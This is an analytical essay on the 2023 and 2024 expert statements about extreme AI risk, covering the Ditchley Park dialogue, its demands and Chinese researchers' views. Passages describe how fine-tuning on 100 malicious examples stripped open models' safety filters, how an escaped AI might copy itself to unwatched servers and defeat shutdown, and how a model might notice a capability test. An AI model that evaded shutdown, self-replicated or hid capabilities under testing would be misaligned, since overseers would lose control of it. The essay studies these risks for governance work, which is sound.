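The revised version said governments must be ready to "halt" both development and deployment, rather than only "pause development" as in the first version. It also said they must be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in key social roles. It extended liability to harms that foreseeably arise when a developer deploys a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. Without this change, a company might have escaped liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

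The list of research problems grew from five to nine, with additions such as testing whether a model would use its dangerous capabilities. The authors conceded they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time. If it could not, they wrote, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop companies from cutting corners.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while each year chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. If the three growth rates multiply, the effective computation behind the largest models grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). This calculation is not in the paper, and the 2.5 figure comes from a study of computer vision,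 so it may not hold for language models.

Other passages became milder. The authors first wrote that advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented control challenges, then revised this to say that AI "may soon pose" them. They had also written that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. In the revision, they described existing AI frameworks as far less developed and credited China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with positive first steps. They dropped the admission that, if advanced autonomous AI systems arrived today, "we would not know how to make them safe". The only change to the sentence about extinction was the removal of the word "even".

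The abstract of the longer version mentions a lack of consensus about "how exactly" extreme risks arise and about how to manage them. The printed abstract mentions only the disagreement about managing them, a small cut that makes the authors look more united than they were.

The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, presented the article as the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. This claim is hard to reconcile with the first version, in which 24 of the same 25 people had agreed on many of the same priorities seven months earlier.

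### Who wrote it?

Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann, who worked under Bengio at the Mila institute in Montreal, probably did most of the drafting. Their names come last and carry an equal-contribution mark, which in machine learning usually identifies joint lead authors. The Oxford press release also lists both as interview contacts. Mindermann later became scientific lead of the first *International AI Safety Report*, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Sören MINDERMANN* (2025).

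The co-authors may not all have approved the final wording of the *Science* article. In a reply under the Alignment Forum post, someone who was apparently a lead author recalled "no further round of approval from the other authors" for the last edits. The reply seems to be about whether to keep Daniel Kahneman, who had died before publication, on the byline. Because the commenter was unsure of the memory and did not describe the edits, the reply is a reason for caution in attributing the article's exact wording to Yao or Xue, but not for doubting that they supported its main demands.

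The paper gives little evidence of what the four authors in China contributed. None of the 59 references in the first version are to their work. The longer version of the revision cites two papers by Xue and colleagues on "agile governance" to support a sentence about avoiding inflexible laws that quickly become outdated. Xue may have suggested them, but another author could just as easily have added them. Xue and Gao would most plausibly have contributed on governance, since both study policy and, as Concordia AI noted, sat on a ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

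The English-language coverage quoted none of the four Chinese co-authors. TIME quoted Bengio, Russell and Abbeel, and the Oxford press release quoted eight authors, all at Western or Israeli universities.

An unnamed co-author, commenting under a web copy of Bengio and colleagues' first version, was pleased that it brought together top academics from China and the West "with no participation from industry". The claim about industry is too strong, because Abbeel was president of a robotics company, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind. None of the company ties declared in 2024 belonged to the four co-authors in China.

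### The paper in Chinese, and Zhang's lower figure

A week after the *Science* article appeared, Xue's school published a full Chinese translation beside the English text, in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The translation keeps the references to extinction (灭绝), pervasive surveillance and the power to halt development. It omits the whistleblower protections and incident reporting that regulators would mandate in the English version. It also weakens the requirement that governments be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, replacing "license" with "manage" (管理).

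These differences make the Chinese text less demanding of both companies and the state, but they are weak evidence that the translators intended to soften it. Tsinghua University credits the translation partly to the institute that Xue heads, but does not say whether Xue checked it. The translators also dropped less sensitive phrases, such as AI's potential to "progress explosively", and anyone who reads English can compare the two texts paragraph by paragraph.

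Zhang Ya-Qin's remarks between the two versions are better evidence of how firmly a co-author held to the demands. At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang said that AI developers should spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk, Yicai reported. That is far below the one-third of research budgets demanded in the October paper, unless Zhang meant 10 percent of all company spending. Two months later the *Science* article repeated the one-third demand with Zhang's name on it. Zhang may have thought 10 percent more realistic for a Beijing audience, or may never have cared much about the exact number.

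## What happened at Ditchley Park, and what did the statement demand?

Four days before the October paper came out, two of its Chinese co-authors, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, finished a three-day meeting with Western colleagues at Ditchley Park. Nineteen people then signed a joint statement that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register powerful models and to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous one. Developers would have to show regulators that their systems would not cross certain red lines. The English text has fewer than 500 words and does not specify most of what a government would need to know to act on it.

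### Three days in October

FAR AI organised and facilitated the meeting, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners, according to FAR AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series, according to another FAR AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The four conveners brought together more than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries.

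The meeting ended on 20 October. The IDAIS website puts 31 October beside the name "IDAIS-Oxford", but that is the day CHAI released the statement.

Nobody has published a detailed account of the discussions. The closest thing is a guide to running such meetings, which Heide co-wrote and which came out on the same day as the statement. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended that participants speak only for themselves and be free to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it. They also suggested that organisers might publish only some participants' names. They don't describe Ditchley, and they admit to limited experience with this kind of dialogue, but what outsiders know about Ditchley fits their recommendations well.

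At least two people who attended did not sign, going by the attendance given in Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). They may have disagreed with the text, but they may also have had an employer who would not have liked it, attended as staff, or preferred to keep their attendance private. Their identities are unknown, so the missing signatures are not good evidence of a split.

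Even if the value of such a meeting lies in frank private talk, Guest and colleagues gave a reason to publish a statement with Chinese signatories. American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they expect the other side to neglect it too, and a public text signed by experts from both countries makes that expectation harder to hold. This is similar to the "common knowledge" argument for the Extinction statement, except that the audience is two rival countries rather than a profession.

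The setting was less neutral than the guide recommends. Guest and colleagues suggested places such as Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both powers. Britain is an American ally, and the Ditchley Foundation describes its purpose as the renewal of "democratic societies, states and alliances", which fits oddly with a meeting that included scientists from Beijing. Guest and colleagues also warned that most experts from third countries come from American allies, so inviting them can make a dialogue feel skewed against China. Having Yao and Zhang as co-conveners presumably helped counter that impression.

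Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. The comparison is generous, since the first meeting in the series lasted three days. Guest and colleagues also describe a less encouraging side of Pugwash: some people thought it too friendly to communism, others thought it too hostile, and President Johnson's administration avoided it for fear of political attacks.

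In the press release, the two Western conveners sounded stricter than the two Chinese ones. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell added that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and engineering, and Yao called for people to work together as a global community, according to CHAI. Neither mentioned existential risk or a prohibition there. One sentence from each person may be too little to show a real disagreement, and all four signed the same demands.

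### Nineteen names

Four of the signatories, Yao, Zeng and the two Zhangs, worked in China. Six others were in the United States, four in Britain, three in Canada and one in Switzerland. The remaining signatory, Karine Perset, had no affiliation on the original list, but IDAIS later placed her at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries.

Three of the seven signatories with Chinese surnames work outside China: Yang-Hui He in London, Xin Chen in Zurich and Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley whom Tsinghua AIR introduced to its readers as the most cited scholar in AI security and privacy. This count should leave them out. Researchers in China work under a different government and for different employers, so the ethnic background of these three is not evidence of opinion there.

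IDAIS now labels 20 people as signatories of the Oxford statement, but the original document had 19. The extra name is McGurk, who is not on the list that CHAI released in October 2023. McGurk may have signed late, or whoever built the page may have added the label because McGurk helped to organise the event.

Several signatories had also helped run the meeting. Russell founded CHAI, Adam Gleave headed FAR AI, and Heide was the press contact. None of the 19 represented OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or a large Chinese technology company. Zhang HongJiang of BAAI came closest to representing a developer. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as both a leading developer of frontier models and a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city of Beijing.

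### The risks they named

The signatories first warned about misuse. They wrote that frontier systems already produced convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that people could easily get around developers' safety filters. There was good evidence that the filters were easy to get around. Concordia AI reported that autumn that a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara had trained several open-source models on just 100 malicious examples, which took one hour on one graphics processor. The models then produced harmful content but otherwise remained about as useful as before.

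The signatories called it a serious risk that future systems might "escape human control altogether" but, unlike the October paper, didn't explain how this would happen. They added that even aligned AI systems, meaning systems that do what their designers want, could destabilise existing institutions or take away their power. This implies that solving the technical problem would not be enough, since a perfectly obedient system can still help a small group take over a country.

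The signatories believed that these dangers, "taken together", mean AI may pose an existential risk. They gave no argument for this conclusion in the statement. Misinformation is not an existential risk by itself, and a terrorist attack with a biological weapon would probably leave survivors, so the conclusion must depend mostly on loss of control, or on several dangers making each other worse. The statement does not include the word "extinction", but FAR AI described the purpose of the meeting as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction".

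### Registration above a threshold that nobody set

The first regulatory demand was that anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above "a certain capability threshold" must register it. This would also apply to open-source copies and to derivatives (models made by modifying another model). Registration was meant to give governments information they lacked about who was building what.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who signed the statement, had already helped to design a register. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed in July that developers confidentially tell the government a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, while keeping the model itself. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers could ask a developer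 for evidence of registration before buying. Hadfield later helped to write a longer design, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which added a check of each entry twice a year and fines set as a percentage of annual turnover.

Both designs are milder than a licence, because a government that receives the form learns about the model but gains no new power to refuse it. McKernon and colleagues explicitly left out licensing and mandatory standards. They wanted developers to register models before deployment. The Ditchley signatories went further by calling for registration of a model's creation, which seems to mean a company would have to register a model before finishing it, or at least before deciding whether to release it.

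If the registration threshold depends on what a model can do, and a developer must register before creating the model, the developer has to know the capabilities of something that doesn't exist yet. Developers can partly forecast these capabilities from the size of the training run, but they are sometimes surprised.

The usual solution is to use computation as a proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that people often confuse. A compute threshold is easy to measure and can identify models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and helps to decide when a developer needs more safety measures. A risk threshold is based on how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. The Ditchley signatories asked for a capability threshold, which is closer to their concerns than a compute threshold but much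 harder to apply.

European law took the easier option of a computation threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways for a developer to get frontier capabilities while staying under such a limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or letting it do more computation when it answers. A capability threshold like the one in the Ditchley statement would catch all four, so in this respect it is better than a limit on training computation.

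A government also has to decide whether its threshold should change over time, whichever measure it picks. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to set it just above GPT-4, which would have covered very few models in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the European limit by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed a limit ten times as high. A fixed capability threshold would also eventually cover models that are ordinary by then, and a regulator might spend most of its time on them.

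Open-source derivatives would add even more registrants. People constantly publish modified versions of popular models, and the statement, read literally, would require each of these people to register, along with everyone who runs a copy at home. Hadfield and colleagues had avoided this by requiring only developers to register and forbidding everyone else to use unregistered models. The Ditchley signatories may have intended the same arrangement, but the text doesn't contain it.

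### Data centres, audits and predictions

The signatories also called on governments to monitor large-scale data centres and track AI incidents. Data centres are worth monitoring because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one or a few places, and those chips are harder to hide than software. Owners of large centres would probably have to report how many chips they have and who rents them. The signatories did not say how large "large-scale" is or what counts as an incident, which could be anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an AI system's attempted escape.

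Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security, to see whether a thief could steal its models, and the safety of those models, to see what they might do even if nobody stole them. Somebody would have to accredit the auditors, give them access and decide what happens to a company that fails, and all of this is missing. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had algorithm registration and security reviews, though these did not focus on frontier safety.

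The statement's most original demand is that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems will behave, both in outside evaluations and after release. If a company predicts that its model can't find serious flaws in software, and an auditor then sees it find several, the regulator learns that the model has this ability and that the company does not understand its own product. The second finding is a reason to be more careful with whatever the company builds next. A reader might conclude that the requirement would cost little to introduce, and that the only good objection is that companies would have a reason to make their predictions vague.

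These ideas also appeared outside Ditchley. The guide by Guest and colleagues includes an "overarching plan" that they took from papers by leading figures in Western AI governance. It consists of licensing for cutting-edge training runs, safety evaluations before deployment and the tracking of computing clusters. The Chinese conveners could well have shaped the final statement, but most of its policies were already circulating in English.

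### Red lines and the shutdown of every copy

The signatories recommended "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate termination of an AI system, including all copies of it, but they did not specify any. The next meeting in the series, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines.

Russell, one of the conveners, had given some examples in July 2023, which may show what he had in mind. In *AI Regulation*, an opening statement to a United States Senate hearing, Russell (2023) proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves. He also proposed removing from the market any system that breaks the rules in other ways, such as by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Self-replication makes a good red line because an observer can tell whether it has happened. People would not agree on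 where "manipulating people" starts, so it would make a poor one.

Shutting down all copies is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that once the weights are public, there is no way to roll back every existing copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had made the same point about a month before the statement, and its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, was one of the 19 signatories.

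So the group must have known that the demand conflicts with open release. A government that took the demand seriously would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model that might later cross a red line, or find a way to gain access to private computers around the world. The first option seems much more likely. The signatories did not draw this conclusion in the text, perhaps because some of them valued open-source AI, and perhaps because discussing it would have taken up the whole meeting. The point would have been especially delicate for China, where companies have since released many of the strongest open-weight models.

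Worse, a system that has escaped control may already have copied itself to servers that nobody is watching, in which case the shutdown procedure fails in the situation it was meant for. The demand for a shutdown procedure therefore only makes sense together with the others. Data centre monitoring helps to find the copies, security audits make theft less likely, and proof of safety is supposed to prevent the line from being crossed.

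Governments would have to "cooperate to instantiate and preserve" the capacity for shutdown. This is probably the statement's most diplomatically difficult demand. If an American model crossed a red line while copies were running in Shanghai, Chinese authorities would have to switch them off quickly, relying on what people in another country told them. The same would apply in reverse. The statement does not specify who would give the order or what evidence would be enough.

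### Proof to the regulators

Under the statement, developers should "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the *Science* article later did. But tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a problem the article acknowledged.

If the red line is unauthorised self-replication, a developer can test a model by giving it the means to copy itself in a test environment. If it makes a copy, the answer is clear. If it doesn't, the model may be incapable of it, may have needed better instructions, or may have noticed the test. In 2023 nobody had a method that could rule out the last two explanations for a sufficiently capable system, and the signatories more or less admitted this when they wrote that adequate safety would require "immense research progress". Depending on what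 evidence regulators accepted, the demand could have stopped the most advanced models for years or required only some test results and a signature.

The English wording is also unclear about timing. Developers should provide the proof "prior to deployment as well as during training for the most advanced models". The phrase "for the most advanced models" may apply only to training, in which case every developer would need to satisfy a regulator before release, or to both stages, in which case only the frontier companies would. The second reading is more plausible, because regulators could not handle every small model.

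During training, a developer would presumably test saved versions of the unfinished model at intervals and stop if one came too close to a red line. The text does not require anyone's permission to start training, so Bengio's remark in the press release about demonstrating safety "before training" goes beyond what he signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows what a requirement before training might involve. A compute threshold would flag the largest planned runs for audits or other risk assessment before they begin, and only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. This would burden few companies, since only a handful can carry out such a run, and only once or twice a year.

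### One third of research and development

The signatories called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to AI safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The October paper had the same fraction, but for "safety and ethical use", so the Ditchley wording makes it harder for a company to count work on areas such as copyright or fairness. The statement still doesn't define safety, and much ordinary engineering, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes a model both safer and more useful.

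The signatories recommend mandatory registration, but they only "call on" developers to make a voluntary commitment on safety spending. If it agreed, a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research would have to put $1 billion into safety, and it might reasonably ask whether there were enough safety researchers to hire. The statement is more convincing as a sign of how inadequate the signatories thought safety spending was than as a spending target.

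They also wanted a global network of institutions for safety research and governance. They wrote that advanced systems must be demonstrably aligned with the designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values". The two can conflict, most obviously when the designer is malicious. People in Beijing and Berkeley may also disagree about which norms are appropriate, and a short consensus statement could not settle that.

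### The English and Chinese versions

CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese above a single list of signatories and did not indicate which version takes precedence. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text the "English original" (英文原文), which suggests that the Chinese is a translation. Both versions make the same demands, but the wording differs in several places.

| English | Chinese | What the Chinese means literally |
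|---|---|---|
| AI "may pose" an existential risk | 将……构成生存性风险 | AI will pose an existential risk |
| AI safety is a "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | a common interest of the whole world |
| Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须向监管机构证明……以获得监管机构的批准 | must prove to regulators, so as to obtain their approval |
| "existing institutions" | 现有的社会机制 | existing social mechanisms |
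| "appropriate norms and values" | 社会规范与价值观 | social norms and values |
| one third of AI R&D "on AI safety" | 用于人工智能安全研究 | on AI safety research |

The change from "may" to "will" is smaller than it looks, because a risk is already a possibility. "AI will pose an existential risk" means that the danger will exist, not that AI will destroy humanity. The English is hedged twice, because there may be a danger, and that danger may or may not come about. Someone who suspects that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity could sign the English sentence but shouldn't sign the Chinese one.

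This could be a deliberate strengthening, because the translators used 可能 for "may" three times in the same paragraph. But 将 often just marks the future, which fits "in the coming decades". I lean towards a loose translation, and a cautious reader probably would too. Either way, the Chinese version doesn't prove that Yao or Zeng was more certain of the danger than Bengio was. They all signed both versions or, if the English is the original, may have discussed only that one.

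"Public good" is an economic term for something that people can benefit from without using it up and that nobody can easily keep others from enjoying, such as clean air. Markets supply too little of such goods because everyone hopes someone else will pay, which is why the next clause in the English text is about public and private investment and the wide sharing of advances. "Common interest" conveys the goodwill but not the economic argument, so it is less clear to a Chinese reader why governments should pay. The organisers seem to have preferred the exact term later. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese account of the 2024 Venice meeting is titled *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which uses 全球公共产品, the standard translation of "global public good".

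The difference over regulators matters most, at least on paper. In the Chinese version, the developer must obtain approval, which describes a licensing system. In the English version, the developer should satisfy the regulators, with no mention of what happens otherwise. But it is hard to see why a developer should have to satisfy regulators who could not refuse, and Russell's "Full stop" shows that at least one convener read the English the same way as the Chinese. The Chinese version also settles the ambiguity about timing by applying the requirement to the most advanced models both in training and before deployment.

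The last three differences in the table might affect how Chinese readers understand the statement. "Social mechanisms" is vaguer than "institutions" and sounds less like a warning that AI could take power away from a government. "Social norms and values" drops the word "appropriate", which in English leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A Chinese official could easily fit the phrase to existing rules on socialist values, though nothing shows that the translators intended this. The narrower wording on funding, "safety research", would exclude some safety work, such as monitoring a released product.

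Approval and "will" make the Chinese stronger, while "common interest" and "social mechanisms" make it softer. The Chinese translation of the *Science* article the following May also softened the wording by changing "license" to "manage". These changes look more like small choices by several translators than a policy of adapting the message for China.

The organisers have since retranslated the statement's opening sentence into Chinese. The new version on the IDAIS website calls the risks "unacceptable" (不可接受) instead of "intolerable" (不可容忍). Tsinghua AIR's English notice of 6 November has "intolerable risks", so someone there apparently translated the Chinese back into English instead of copying the original. Such a discrepancy is harmless in a press notice but would be less so in an agreement between governments. Guest and colleagues noted that slightly wrong translations of Chinese documents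 had already helped to mislead Americans about Chinese AI policy, and recommended that experts from both sides write shared glossaries.

### What the Financial Times reported

Many English-language readers learned of the statement from the Financial Times, which covered it just before the Bletchley summit and led with the Chinese signatories. Its article gets the main points right, including registration, audits and shutdown procedures, but three details don't match the statement's text.

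The statement includes only an "international coordination process", not the international regulatory body that the newspaper reported the group wanted. A coordination process could be a yearly meeting of officials, without a regulator's staff, rules or authority over the people it regulates. All the regulation in the statement is domestic, apart from the cooperation on shutdown. This matters for the Chinese signatories, because it would have been much bolder for a Beijing academic to sign a call for a foreign body with power over Chinese companies.

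The newspaper also rounded the spending demand down from one third to 30 per cent, a small error that comes to $100 million a year for the company with a $3 billion budget. It reported the signatories as warning that AI "will" pose an existential risk, where the English text has "may". The Chinese text would support "will", but a reporter shortening the English sentence could have arrived at the same word by accident.

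The claim that the signatories attended the Bletchley summit is harder to check. Concordia AI's list of non-governmental Chinese participants includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng worked, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI itself, but not Tsinghua or BAAI. The list may be incomplete, so Yao and the two Zhangs could have attended. However, the statement came out of Ditchley, and no one has reported that the British government helped draft it.

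The Financial Times judged the proposals more focused on existential risk than President Biden's executive order of the same week, which also dealt with discrimination and jobs, or the European Union's draft AI Act, which emphasised rights such as privacy. That is fair, but the statement did not bind any government, and its signatories had no power to enact anything. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, nevertheless lists the IDAIS (2023) text as "enacted" on 31 October 2023, in the same format that it uses for laws.

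## How did Chinese AI researchers argue about extinction risk?

The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk but gave no argument for it, so their reasons have to be found in speeches and interviews. Zeng gave the fullest argument. It was also the most unusual, because he thinks AI could cause human extinction without first becoming superintelligent. Yao and the two Zhangs mostly compared AI with nuclear technology or weapons, and Xue worried that governments would act too late. Other Chinese researchers prioritized other problems or doubted that a pause would work, though the most eminent of them, Zhang Bo, also warned about superintelligence.

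### Zeng's two routes to extinction

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. The two outside experts who briefed it were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. China's ambassador gave a separate speech, and Zeng said he was offering a "personal view", according to the verbatim record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

Zeng told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the near term and the long term. In the near term, he said, people have no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI would not know what life and death are. In the long term, he argued, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. He thought solving this might take decades.

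The near-term argument skips several steps. A chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings exploits human weaknesses, but it doesn't threaten the species. Other parts of the speech suggest how things could get worse. Zeng opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries, because it might amplify deception and distrust, and he wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. One could combine these concerns into a scenario, which Zeng didn't describe himself, where AI with no concept of death helps push two nuclear powers into war. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so his near-term argument supports a warning about catastrophe better than one about extinction.

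Zeng's own text of the speech, published the next day as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), differs slightly from the UN record. In the UN record, both kinds of AI could cause extinction because they can exploit human weaknesses. Zeng's text gives that reason only for the short-term risk, and attributes the long-term risk to AI having no reason to protect people. His version is clearer and presumably what he meant.

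Zeng's long-term argument also differs from the one in the October paper, in which Bengio and colleagues worried about a system that seeks power as a means to some other goal. Zeng asked why a far more intelligent being would care about people at all. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes, in English, a 2023 remark in which he said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He asked why it should treat people kindly if they can't treat other living things kindly.

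Zeng therefore told the Council that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment, a remedy that is not in any of the four joint texts. One objection is that a superintelligence would not necessarily copy people's better behaviour. An AI system with a badly chosen goal would keep that goal even if everyone became kind to animals.

Zeng's remedy makes more sense if AI gets its values mainly from human data, which is roughly what he believes. At the end of April 2026, he and Xue joined a discussion on Capitol Hill organised by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China, published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In the discussion, Zeng called AI a mirror. Researchers at his institute had identified 94 classes of safety threat from AI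 and, he said, found a counterpart for each in human society. On this view, a kinder society would eventually produce better training data, though the old data would still exist and the change might take generations.

By 2026 Zeng also described loss of control more concretely, saying that it depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when and how to intervene. A person who formally approves every decision an AI system makes cannot use that authority if the system works too fast to check.

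Zeng added that nobody may ever be able to build completely safe AI, and cited the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their work doesn't justify this claim by itself. Gödel and Turing showed that no general method can settle every mathematical question or predict what every possible program will do, but an engineer can still prove that a particular program has a particular property. Zeng's practical conclusion, that developers should make AI as safe as they can before making it more powerful, doesn't depend on the mathematics.

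Zeng still made the near-term argument. He told Sanders that people's misunderstanding of current AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without superintelligence. But he was more hopeful about the distant future than fellow panelist David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng thought a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic", and that people might improve alongside it.

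### Comparisons with nuclear technology

In May 2023, about two weeks before the Extinction statement came out, Zhang Ya-Qin said in a short video from China's state broadcaster that nations should put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances (CGTN, *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). This was a strong position for a former president of Baidu.

In the same year, Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology. In the translation by Wasil and Durgin, he said that if humankind had a choice, it would perhaps be best not to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium. He probably meant that people can't undo such a discovery, so they have to control it. He is unlikely to have been arguing for giving up AI, since he was running an institute that develops it for industry.

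Zhang HongJiang used the nuclear comparison to argue for spending on AI safety. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, he had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI should also devote 10 or 15 percent to safety, since it "may also lead to human extinction". Zhang believed the 95 percent figure, but it is hearsay, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

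Zhang HongJiang's figure of 10 or 15 percent is more revealing, because he had signed a statement at Ditchley that asked for at least a third. Zhang Ya-Qin had also named 10 percent, in Beijing in March 2024, and it is unlikely that both misspoke. They seem to have thought that developers in China could accept about 10 percent, and to have treated one third as an aspiration.

At the UN Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out an important weakness in the nuclear comparison. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace. Copies of a program are also harder for inspectors to count than fuel rods, so AI is likely to be harder to control than reactors.

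Yao went further than either Zhang. In July 2024 he said that AI poses a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). One argument for this ranking is that nuclear and biological weapons need people to use them and would probably leave some survivors, whereas a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for them. But the ranking depends on such an AI being possible, and someone who doubts that should rank AI below both kinds of weapon.

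Yao's reasons seem to come from his decades in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove that an algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input, or prove how often it fails. In Yicai's July 2025 article *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, lacks such theoretical guarantees. He also said it was arriving faster than people had expected.

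In 2023 Yao talked more about cooperation than about extinction. At a Beijing conference that June, he and Russell discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests and how countries could cooperate before an AGI arms race began, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. He has also warned publicly about more ordinary problems. In the month that he ranked AI above nuclear weapons, he told an audience in Shanghai that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage, according to Sun (2024), *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*.

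### Xue and Gao on slow governments

Xue usually talks much more about rules and institutions than about how AI might kill people. In July 2024 the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News quoted him on maximising the benefits of AI while minimising the risks. He said China had a fairly complete system for this and called for more dialogue between governments.

A later interview suggests that Xue does worry about extreme risks. In July 2026 he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI brings three main kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole. He found loss of control the most concerning and thought it had already begun to emerge, according to the translation by Pekingnology (2026). He said that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems and must avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself with no engineers involved. When the interviewer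 asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improving AI but didn't say yes or no.

In the discussion with Sanders, Xue gave three reasons why international efforts had not been very effective: the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries from cooperating. To address the gap in speed, he proposed "agile governance", in which governments quickly adopt rules they know are incomplete and fix them later. They should also work with companies to identify risks, he argued, and avoid heavy punishment except where there is clear danger to the public interest.

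This works well for deepfakes or chatbots for children, where a bad rule causes some harm and the regulator then corrects it. It works much less well for extinction, since nobody would survive to correct the rule. Xue's exception for clear danger helps only if officials can see the danger before it is too late, and he had just listed uncertainty about the risks as an obstacle. An agile government would still need some strict rules in advance, such as the red lines Xue signed in 2024, for the few risks it cannot learn from.

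Gao, the other policy scholar among the seven, argued at a Hong Kong forum in December 2023 that technical alignment cannot replace governance by many parties, including outside auditors. Gao also told the forum, which Concordia AI moderated, that there was an "emergency" for the world to define AGI more clearly. Without a definition, governments would find it hard to write effective rules.

### What the signatories disagreed about

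Their disagreement about timing matters most for policy. If Zeng is right that today's AI could cause a catastrophe, rules that apply only above a high capability threshold miss part of the problem. Yao is concerned about AGI, and rules for the most advanced systems would mostly address that concern. Zhang Ya-Qin's timetable is less clear. An unsigned text on the website of Tsinghua AIR, the institute he directed, put true AGI perhaps ten or even twenty years away, but this may not have been his own estimate.

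They also blamed different things. Zeng blamed AI's lack of understanding and the bad example people set, Yao blamed the missing guarantees, and Xue blamed the slowness of governments. These explanations can all be true, and someone could work on all of these problems at once. But it would be wrong to quote Zeng's argument about ants as the shared view of the Chinese scientists who signed the same statement.

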